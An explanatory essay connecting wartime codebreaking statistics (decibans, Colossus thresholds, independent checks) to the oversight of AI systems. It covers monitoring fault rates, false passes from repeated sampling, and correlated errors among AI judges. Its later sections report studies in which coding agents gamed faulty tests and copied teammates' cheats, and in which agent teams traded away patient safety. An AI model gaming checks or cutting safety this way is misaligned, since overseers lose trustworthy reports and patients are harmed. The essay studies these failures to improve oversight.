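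Abraham Wald, a statistician in the United States, independently developed a theory of such sequential tests during the war. In his version, the tester sets an upper and a lower limit and collects evidence until the score reaches one of them. On average, this takes fewer observations than a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Statisticians now use the term e-value for any non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. That hypothesis is usually that nothing unusual is happening.

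An overseer could use a running score to notice when an AI system gets worse. Suppose 5% of a coding system's changes are normally faulty, and the overseer wants to know if an update has raised this to 10%. Each faulty change adds 3 decibans to the score (from the ratio 10% ÷ 5%), and each sound one subtracts 0.23 (from 90% ÷ 95%). If the alarm is set at 20 decibans, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on. The alarm will take about 220 changes on average if the rate has doubled, and about 50 if it has risen to 20%. By contrast, someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every change will eventually get a false alarm.

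The limit on false alarms depends on the assumed normal rate of 5%, but not on the 10% figure, which affects only how quickly the alarm goes off. If the normal rate were really 7%, the average factor would be 1.02 per change, and over 100 changes the limit on false alarms would rise from 1% to about 8%. The overseer must also be able to tell which changes are faulty. If reviewers miss more faults after the update than before, the score could stay low while the system gets worse.

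### When the numbers are guesses

A score in decibans looks precise even when its inputs are guesses, and Turing was open about this. He estimated one in five million for the VG rule by multiplying 1/500, "a complete guess", by 1/15, another guess, and by 1/676, which he thought was hardly a guess at all. When he counted the letters of English, he chose the frequency of X more or less at random, as a compromise between normal writing and telegrams.

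He replied that there was no point in making the starting estimate very accurate, and that a cryptographer's experience was itself a kind of statistics. A rough estimate was enough in this case. Three messages with VG in the same place provided 85 decibans of evidence. If his estimate of 1/500 was ten times too high or too low, the final odds would be 6 to 1 or 600 to 1 instead of 60 to 1, still favouring the rule. Simpson also saw no need to agonise over the starting odds for JN 25.

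Turing's reply covers the starting odds, which enter the total only once. An error in a frequency is added again each time that kind of evidence appears, so an error of half a deciban in each of 100 items could add up to 50 decibans. The reply also holds only if the evidence is strong. In the invented example of the AI proof, no check was worth more than five decibans, so starting odds that were wrong by a factor of ten would outweigh any single check. An overseer with a few weak checks and no measured error rates would get a total that mostly reflected the starting guess. Writing the guess down would at least let a colleague try a different one and see whether the conclusion changed.

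## How the standard of proof rose with the number of settings tried

On Colossus, the starting odds could be calculated. A run on the first two chi wheels tried 1,271 settings, one of which was right, so each setting began with odds of 1 to 1,270. Runs that set more wheels at once began with longer odds, and the Newmanry, the section that operated Colossus, required a higher score before accepting their results.

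### Sigma-age

Operators judged a score by its sigma-age, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded the score expected by chance. If a wrong setting agrees with the text at any one place with probability *p*, it will agree at about *Np* of *N* places, with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)).

Good and colleagues print the record of a 6,020-letter message. The first run on it covered 3,106 places. A wrong setting would agree at about 1,553 of them, with a standard deviation of 28. The best setting agreed at about 1,656, which was only 53% of the places but 3.7 standard deviations above the number expected from a wrong setting (a "sigma-age" of 3.7).

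Good and colleagues give two thresholds for each kind of run, for use when no other setting scored close to the best one. The last column below is calculated from the normal curve, which fits the scores of wrong settings well.

| Wheels set by the run | Most settings tried | "Good" (6 to 1 on) | "Certain" (50 to 1 on) | Chance scores expected above the "certain" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.003 |
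| 2 | 1,271 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 36,859 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 958,334 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 22,041,682 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.002 |

(Good and colleagues print the last number of settings as 23,561,898, a slip in the multiplication.)

A wrong setting has about one chance in 14,000 of scoring at least 3.8, and one in 13 billion of scoring at least 6.4. The thresholds rose just fast enough to offset the extra settings, so the expected number of wrong settings reaching them by chance hardly changed.

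The required scores did not have to rise very far, because high scores become rare so quickly. The evidence in a score, in decibans, is roughly 2.17 times the square of its sigma-age, so going from 3.8 to 6.4 adds about 58 decibans. A five-wheel run has about 540,000 times as many settings as a one-wheel run, which lowers the starting odds by 57 decibans. In general, ten times as many settings required ten more decibans of evidence.

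Nobody could run all five wheels at once. *The Special Fish Report* (Small, 1944), an American account of the section's methods, gives eight minutes as the average time for a two-wheel run. At that rate, a five-wheel run would have taken about 96 days.

The higher thresholds also applied when an operator flogged a message by running two more wheels with every setting that had a sigma-age above 2. She tested only about 17,000 combinations this way instead of 760,000, but Good and colleagues still required the full four-wheel score because a sigma-age of 2 was so little evidence. If only the number of combinations mattered, a threshold of about 5 would have kept chance scores as rare as in the table, so their rule seems cautious.

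### Why a rare score could still be wrong

Dividing 1 by a figure in the table's last column overstates the odds. A two-wheel run produces only 0.004 chance scores above 4.5, so the division gives odds of more than 200 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. Good and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the statistician's fallacy, and their own section made the same mistake at first. A wrong setting reaches 4.0 about once in 30,000 times. Dividing 30,000 by the 1,271 settings gives odds of about 23 to 1, but the real odds were nearer 3 to 1. Until the section adopted decibans from Hut 8, staff tended to persist with messages with such scores because they did not believe the odds could be much below 20 to 1.

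The calculation leaves out how often the right setting scores so high. It also treats a score of exactly 4.0 as "4.0 or more", a range that includes much stronger results. Good and colleagues have an approximate formula for the factor that avoids both mistakes, where *N* is the length of the message and *s* the sigma-age:

factor = (25 / √*N*) × e^(*s*²/2)

For a message of 3,600 letters, a score of 4.0 gives a factor of about 1,240, which almost exactly cancels the starting odds of 1 to 1,270. The absence of a close rival then raises the odds to about 3 to 1. The table lists the same score as "good", or 6 to 1, so the table's odds are only approximate. Good and colleagues note that the true figure varied with the radio link, the length of the message and the day's motor pattern.

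### Rival settings

A close rival weakened the evidence because only one setting could be right. If *S*₁ is the best sigma-age in a run and *S*₂ the second best, the odds in favour of the best are roughly

odds = e^(*S*₁²/2) / (e^(*S*₂²/2) + *C*)

*C* accounts for all the other settings. It grows with their number and with the chance that the right setting would have scored below the runner-up.

The section turned this formula into charts. Tony Sale's website, Codes and Ciphers, has worked examples. In a run on the third and fourth chi wheels, a score of 4.5 with a rival at 3.5 gave 15 decibans, or odds of about 32 to 1. A score of 4.0 with the same rival gave 6 decibans, or 4 to 1. In a run on the first two wheels, 3.8 against 3.4 gave odds of 8 to 5. The charts were calculated for a message of about 3,600 letters. They were too strict for very short messages, in which even the right setting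 could not be expected to score so high.

Some wrong settings scored well because of the wheel's pattern rather than by chance. If the pattern nearly repeated every two places, a setting two places from the right one would agree with it almost everywhere and score almost as well. Operators called this a slide. They usually kept the higher-scoring setting for the time being, set the other wheels, and then used a count of all 32 teleprinter characters to choose between the two.

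Occasionally two competing settings were both correct. Good and colleagues give the example of a run in which positions 26 and 17 scored 5.9, and positions 29 and 20 scored 4.1. Both wheels were three places further on in the second setting, which strongly suggested that the intercept station had missed three letters about three-fifths of the way through the message, so each setting was correct for its own part.

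### A limit for any kind of evidence

The Newmanry could set precise thresholds because it knew how incorrect settings scored. A looser limit applies to a running score based on any kind of evidence. If a hypothesis is false and the factor in its favour is calculated correctly, the chance that the factor reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*.

To prove this, take all the possible results that would give a factor of *k* or more. By the definition of the factor, each of them is at least *k* times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The same must hold for their combined probability:

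P(factor reaches *k* if true) ≥ *k* × P(factor reaches *k* if false)

The left side cannot be more than 1, so the probability on the right cannot be more than 1/*k*.

*E-values* (2019) derives the same limit from Markov's inequality, a general rule about averages. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) turns that limit into a test. When the usual assumption is true, someone who rejects it only if the e-value exceeds 20 will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

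The limit is often much higher than the true probability. According to *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024), it is exact only if the factor is always either *k* or zero. On a 3,600-letter Tunny message, a sigma-age of 4.5 gives a factor of about 10,400. The limit on the probability that a wrong setting scores this high is therefore about 1 in 10,400, whereas the normal curve gives about 1 in 294,000.

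The limits for individual candidates add up, so if *n* candidates are wrong, the average number that reach a factor of *k* is at most *n*/*k*. Someone who tests ten times as many candidates needs a factor ten times as large to keep that limit the same.

### Using the same evidence twice

The proof assumes that the hypothesis gives definite probabilities before anyone sees the result. To score a count of the 32 characters properly, a Newmanry codebreaker needed to know how often each character appeared in other messages at their correct settings, which took a lot of preparatory work. One quicker method violated the proof's assumption by taking the expected frequencies from the count itself, which Good and colleagues describe as using the message "as its own sample".

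Choosing a theory after seeing the result exaggerates the evidence for it. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads seven times in ten, and someone then proposes that it is biased to give 70% heads. The result is 2.3 times as probable on that theory as with a fair coin. Any result except exactly five heads would have produced some evidence of bias, because the person chooses the theory to match the result. Over many sets of ten tosses, the factor in favour of bias would average 4.7, whereas it would average 1 if the theory were fixed before the tosses.

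The problem is worse with 32 characters because there are more frequencies to fit. On a long stretch of random characters, the quick method would average about 67 decibans in favour of a pattern, a factor of about five million. Good and colleagues call the method optimistic and say it could overstate the evidence by up to 80 decibans. They had designed it to reject weak candidates when looking for new wheel patterns. The bias did little harm there, because a candidate that scored poorly even with the bias in its favour was unlikely to be right.

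The same problem arises when someone uses a score to pick the best of many candidates and then quotes that score as evidence for the winner. Suppose 100 versions of an AI system guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The best will typically get about 62 right, but on 100 new questions it would average 50. An overseer can either raise the standard to allow for the number of versions, as the Newmanry did for settings, or test the winner on new questions.

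### Finding one right answer among 10,000

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 candidates, exactly one of which is right, and a checker accepts the right one and 1% of the others. About 100 wrong candidates will pass, so a candidate that passes has only about a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

In decibans, each candidate starts at −40, and passing the check raises it by 20 to −20. The Newmanry's standard for "certain" was odds of 50 to 1 on, or +17, so reaching it would take 57 decibans of evidence in all. A single checker could supply that only if it passed no more than about one wrong candidate in 500,000. Showing this by trial, with 95% confidence, would mean testing the checker on about 1.5 million wrong candidates without a false pass. Adding further checks would be easier, but their decibans can be added in full only if the checks do not share errors.

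The number 10,000 matters here because only one candidate is right. If an AI system instead makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and gets a tenth of them right, the same checker will pass about 1,000 right answers and 90 wrong ones. An answer that passes then has a 92% chance of being right, and that chance would be the same with 100 attempts or a million. The number of settings fixed the starting odds on Colossus, but with repeated attempts by an AI system those odds depend on how often the system is right, which the overseer may not know.

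### Repeated attempts with an imperfect checker

Developers often have a language model attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how far this could make up for a weak model. They collected at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that each come with a few tests. They then ran the programs that passed those tests on a much larger set of tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. One program turned fractions into whole numbers but still passed the original tests, because those tests contained only whole numbers.

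A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were false passes. More attempts could not fix this, because each new program that passed was just as likely to be a false pass. In many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have done worse than a strong model with one. Stroebl and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had used the original tests both to choose programs and to mark them.

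They also considered a case where the harm from a false pass was four times the benefit of a correct program. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. If the harm was great enough, the best number was zero.

These models are now old, but the reason for the low limits still applies. The models solved easy tasks in the first few attempts, so most of the later passes came from hard tasks, where correct programs were rare.

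An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.1% chance. The checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is 97% on the first attempt but 17% on the tenth, after nine rejections. The share falls, even though the checker is unchanged, because nine rejections are evidence that the problem is hard.

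Most later studies of choosing the best of many attempts still assumed an accurate checker, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), although checkers are rarely accurate in practice. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues measured the effect on mathematical problems. They grouped accepted answers by how many attempts each had taken, then had human experts and two language models recheck a random sample.

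| Attempts needed | False passes found by human experts | Found by DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Found by Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

By the experts' count, about half of the accepted answers that had taken five to eight attempts were wrong. The language models also found that wrong answers were accepted more often as attempts increased, but in most cases they missed at least half of those errors.

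Rao and colleagues studied training in which developers use accepted answers to improve a model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, 16 attempts per problem produced about three times as many training examples as two attempts, but the model trained on the larger set had a slightly lower average score, 20.7 against 21.7. They attribute the lower score to lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. They also argue that training on answers the model would rarely give can make it unstable, so false passes may not explain the whole difference.

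Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random from the accepted answers. For a given problem, let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. After *N* attempts,

chance of submitting a right answer = (*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt has passed, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The result cannot exceed *a*/*s*, the proportion of accepted answers that are right. If one attempt in 10,000 is right and the checker has a 1% false-pass rate, this limit is about 1%.

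Iyengar also proves that false passes can reduce the chance of success by at most *N* times the false-pass rate, where *N* is the number of attempts. At a rate of 1%, five attempts lose at most five percentage points, so a small number of attempts is fairly safe even with an imperfect checker. At several hundred attempts, the limit is above 100% and is no longer useful.

Finding a right answer can be much easier than choosing it from many attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small and older model, made many attempts at each of a set of mathematical problems, and at least one attempt was right on 98% of them. But when Iyengar chose the most common answer to each problem, the success rate stayed near 43%.

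Some systems submit the answer with the highest score, much as the Newmanry did. As the number of attempts grows, their success rate approaches the accuracy of answers at the very top of the scale. On Colossus, apart from slides, a higher sigma-age meant that a setting was more likely to be right. An AI checker might give its highest scores to unusually persuasive wrong answers, and then more attempts could make the result worse.

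Iyengar's solution is to measure the system first by running the model and the checker on a small set of problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. The results are used to decide how many attempts to make and how strict to be. On new problems, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The measurements may need repeating when the model changes, because Iyengar found on three sets of programming tasks that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests.

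### Publishing the number of attempts

The Newmanry could use its thresholds because staff knew how many settings each run had tried. Someone reading about an AI system's success needs similar information, and some researchers provide it. Feng and colleagues described their system's 13 useful answers and also reported that it had tried 700 Erdős problems. Programming benchmarks often use pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

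It is unclear how often developers give such figures when they announce one striking result. The number of attempts can matter a great deal when an answer has passed only a partial check. In the data from Rao and colleagues, an accepted answer had a 72% chance of being right if it took two attempts, and 51% if it took five to eight. If a sound proof checker has verified a proof, the number only helps show how capable the system is and what the result cost.

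A useful count would include failed attempts, changes to the instructions given to the model, and other problems that the developers tried and dropped. People may forget or leave out some of these, so logging them automatically would be safer. Newman's section had a similar problem with its first machine, which was originally designed to show scores on a screen for operators to copy by hand. Good and colleagues write that copying mistakes and fatigue could substantially reduce the share of messages solved. The section therefore had an automatic printer built into Colossus, even though this delayed the first Colossus by some weeks.

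## Why agreeing checks could share an error

Around February 1944, soon after Colossus started work, the Newmanry used it twice to find wheel patterns from the same message. The two runs began with different random guesses and gave the same answer. Someone then worked through the same figures by hand from a carefully chosen guess and got a much better answer than the two Colossus runs, which were both wrong.

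### Two runs with one wrong answer

The Newmanry's thresholds for a "good" or "certain" score applied when staff already knew the wheel patterns and only had to find the positions. To find the patterns, staff began with the first two chi wheels, which had 41 and 31 positions. Each letter of cipher text gave slight evidence about whether the two wheels had the same symbol, a dot or a cross, at their current positions. (Strictly, the evidence concerned changes from one position to the next.) In a message of 10,168 letters, the usual length for this work, each of the 1,271 pairs of positions came up eight times. Staff added up the evidence for each pair and entered the total in a 41-by-31 grid called a rectangle.

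Staff then used a method called convergence to look for the two patterns that best fitted the grid. A small invented grid shows how it worked. A positive number is evidence that two positions have the same symbol, and a negative number is evidence that they differ.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Position 2 | −1 | 3 |

Suppose a codebreaker guesses that A and B are both dots. Position 1 scores 3 − 1 = 2, which makes it a dot, and position 2 scores −1 + 3 = 2, also a dot. Working back from these gives dots for A and B again, so the process stops with a total of 4. If he instead guesses a dot for A and a cross for B, he reverses the signs in B's column. Position 1 scores 3 + 1 = 4, a dot, and position 2 scores −1 − 3 = −4, a cross. The process stops here too, but the total, ignoring signs, is 8. This answer fits all four numbers.

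Each step finds the best pattern for one wheel while keeping the other fixed, so the total can never fall. But the process stops when changing either wheel alone would not raise the total, even if changing both together would. A real rectangle had many such stopping points. Good and colleagues mention two attempts to work out the number, one of which gave at most 31 and the other probably at least 20.

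The random guesses affected only where each Colossus run began. After that, both runs applied the same rule to the same grid, so they could easily reach the same wrong stopping point. If half of all random guesses led to one such point, two runs would both reach it a quarter of the time. The agreement was good evidence that Colossus had not miscounted, but poor evidence that the patterns were right. The hand method was mathematically the same, so the improvement came from the better first guess, not from working by hand.

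The section also tried a slower method, starting from the wrong answer. Ordinary convergence treated every symbol in the current pattern as certain, whereas the slower method gave less weight to symbols with weak support. After a few steps, it moved away from the wrong answer and reached the better one. Staff took more care over first guesses from then on, but they had no time for the slower method when the section was busy.

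Around 1 March the section also introduced a test of whether the final total was too high to be due to chance. The standard had to be strict because convergence selects the patterns with the highest total, which will be fairly high even in random figures. Under a rule of thumb from July 1944, a message of 10,168 letters needed a total of about 930. That is more than nine standard deviations, twice what the section required for a "certain" setting of two wheels with known patterns.

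### Combining independent runs

Several runs on the same message could still strengthen a result if they used different evidence. When two independent runs agreed on the setting of a wheel, the Newmanry called it a "pick-up" and combined their scores. In an example from Good and colleagues, a run on the third chi wheel alone gives one setting a sigma-age of 2.4. A run on the third and fourth wheels together gives the same setting for the third, with a sigma-age of 3.9. Neither score is high enough to count as "good", but together they make the settings of both wheels "certain".

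The evidence in a score is proportional to the square of its sigma-age, so the squares can be added. Here the sum is 2.4² + 3.9² = 20.97, equivalent to a single score of about 4.6, which is above the 4.5 threshold for "certain" on two wheels.

This arithmetic assumes that a wrong setting's scores in the two runs are independent. The two kinds of run usually counted different letters of the text, so a count that was high by chance in one had no effect on the other.

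Two runs that counted different letters could still share some errors. A slide (a near-repeat in the third wheel's pattern) could make the same wrong setting score well in both. The runs also relied on the same settings for the first two wheels. Operators therefore needed other ways to check a result.

### Letter counts and language

Once an operator had set all five chi wheels, Colossus could remove their effect and compare neighbouring letters, and she could count how often each of the 32 teleprinter characters appeared in the result. Some characters were normally much more common than others, in a pattern that varied between radio networks. Small notes that where nobody had compiled a table of the pattern for a network, the Colossus operators knew it from experience.

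Good and colleagues show such a count for their 6,020-letter message. The score for the last wheel had made all five settings "certain", but some earlier scores were not very strong, so the full count was also worth checking. U normally outnumbered Q, and F outnumbered X. The characters in each pair differed only in their fifth signal. If the fifth wheel had been set wrongly, U and F should not have led by much, but both had clear leads. A few other pairs were in the opposite order to the one expected, but the overall count was much better than average and removed any remaining doubt.

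The letter count was still a statistic from the same tape. The Testery, the section under Major Tester that found the remaining wheels by hand, provided a more independent check when it received the stripped message. Its codebreakers looked for German words. A wrong chi setting might score well by luck in a count of dots and crosses, but that luck would not make it more likely to produce German. Members of the Testery had at first regarded the Newmanry "with some amusement", so they may not have been inclined to trust its results.

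Both sections depended on the same intercepted text, so a letter missed by the intercept station could hinder both. On Colossus it lowered the score of the right setting, though operators could often avoid this problem by using only part of the message. A missed letter was unlikely to make both sections accept the same wrong setting.

The Testery's check was distinct because it used language, and it mattered little whether a person or a machine carried it out. The Newmanry did some of its statistics by hand, and the Testery had a machine, Dragon, that tried short cribs on stripped messages. The two approaches also had different weaknesses. Once the chi wheels were set, many dots in the 37-position motor wheel made a message harder to finish by machine but easier to finish by hand.

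### AI models that make the same mistakes

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so asking models from several companies to check the same candidate may not give an overseer similar protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

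Some wrong options tempt almost anyone, so random picking is a low baseline for how often two models should agree when both are wrong. But the reason two checkers miss the same error hardly matters to an overseer. Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

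Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this does to AI judges. They could not simply count how often two models agreed, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

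Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

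Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses this way. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

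These models are no longer the best, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models chose correctly about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies made little difference to this correlation. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models.

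Independent judges can be too inaccurate to improve a panel. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of cases, about safety, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

### What a second approval is worth

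The evidence a second approval adds, measured in decibans, depends on how the second checker treats candidates that the first has already accepted. Suppose two checkers each accept every right candidate and 10% of wrong ones. Either approval alone adds 10 decibans of evidence that a candidate is right. The table shows how much the second approval adds at different correlations between the checkers' false acceptances. The middle two correlations come from Hossain and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

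| Correlation | Wrong candidates passing the second check after passing the first | Decibans added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.07 | 16% | 7.9 |
| 0.56 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.56 between the checkers' errors, two approvals together multiply the odds that a candidate is correct by about 17 rather than 100. An overseer can give both approvals full weight only if the second checker rejects candidates the first wrongly approved as often as it rejects other wrong ones. Which company made a checker is a poor indicator of whether this condition holds. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

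The Testery's example suggests looking for a different kind of evidence rather than another opinion. If a model has approved a program after reading it, running the program may reveal errors that a second reader would also miss. A formal proof checker does not accept an invalid step because it sounds plausible, as a model can. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for evidence from sources other than language models to add to a panel of AI judges. It warns that average measures of independence can miss the value of a check that helps on only a few questions, such as those where one vote would change the result.

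A second AI reviewer can be more useful for finding errors than for confirming that there are none. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The reviewers only had to notice different errors, and both found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found.

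The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a cheaper outside model was no better than the original one. Song, who worked alone, also had to exclude one set of reviews of uncertain origin and could not verify the other reviews by the original model. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, so finding none would have been weak evidence that a document was sound.

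AI criticism can also improve human reviews. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, in which feedback from a language model made reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on. This does not necessarily show that decisions became more accurate.

### Agents that copy one another

The two Colossus runs shared an error although neither had access to the other's result. AI agents that work together can also copy errors directly from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

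When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. An overseer who compared such programs could easily mistake them for independent solutions.

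In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents got a working method from the record, as well as apparent permission to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

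Early warnings worked much better than late ones. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings only two did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends testing programs on hidden cases before labelling them accepted, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

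Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so cheating may spread less in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, an overseer who wants independent opinions would be wise to collect each agent's verdict before showing it the other agents' verdicts.

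### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail to check because each one concentrates on its own part of the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

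Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, would not have predicted these results.

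On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it harmed patients and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts, and it had information about how each program turned out, which could have influenced the results. The researchers tried to limit this by requiring it to quote evidence.

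Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chats were also unreliable. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. It brought most teams close to that level on the news task, although Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind.

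Appointing a safety lead seems to have made teams more likely to test the complete program and find problems. The specification alone did not have this effect, but it apparently made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work. Neither measure made the checking independent, because the safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team and could have missed the same problems.

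## How a solution was confirmed

Even a wrong story, meaning a stop with no contradiction among its steckers, deciphered the crib letters on its menu. So to find the right story, the codebreakers needed text that the search had not used. They used the rest of the message, then other messages sent on the same key.

### Reading beyond the crib

The six stories from Menu I all left some plugboard letters unplaced. Together they allowed up to 262 complete plugboards that would decipher the crib, only one of which was right.

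To test a story, a codebreaker guessed the missing steckers and deciphered text outside the crib. According to *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys*, if he saw "signs of German clear text", such as a few letters that looked like part of a word, he altered the guessed steckers and tried again. He continued until he had the complete key or a good reason to try another story. The codebreakers called this "running a tape".

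They could work this way because a key with a few errors still produced mostly correct German. Story (a), the right one, left only eight letters to place, and four of those had no partner. If a codebreaker started by assuming that none of the eight had a partner, 22 of the 26 letters would have been right. The current passed through the plugboard twice, so about (22/26)², or 72%, of the text would have come out correctly. With a wrong story, about 4% would have been correct by chance.

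If the decrypted German suddenly turned into nonsense, the middle wheel had probably moved at that point, which helped to fix the ring setting. The codebreaker needed the ring settings to read the day's other messages, because each message began at its own wheel position, which operators identified by the letters on the rings. A key with a wrong ring setting could decrypt most of one message and fail on the next. Once a key had turned a second and a third message into German, it was almost certainly right, since nobody had used those messages to find it.

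### How much text is enough

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician who worked on secret communications at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the war, calculated how much cipher text a codebreaker needs before only one solution makes sense. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) he called this length the unicity distance:

unicity distance = key entropy ÷ redundancy per letter

Key entropy is the number of bits it takes to specify the key. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A letter picked at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because spelling and grammar make it partly predictable. The redundancy is the difference, 3.2 bits per letter.

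The formula comes from counting the wrong keys that give sensible text. Only about one in 2^(3.2*n*) strings of *n* letters makes sense as English. If the key entropy is *H*, there are 2^*H* keys, and a wrong one produces a roughly random string. The expected number of wrong keys that give sensible text is therefore 2^(*H* − 3.2*n*), which falls to one when 3.2*n* equals *H*.

A simple substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to assign the substitutes, so the key entropy is 88 bits. Dividing by 3.2, the redundancy of English in bits per letter, gives about 28 letters. Shannon noted that this agreed with experience, since a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while at 20 letters it was usually easy to find several.

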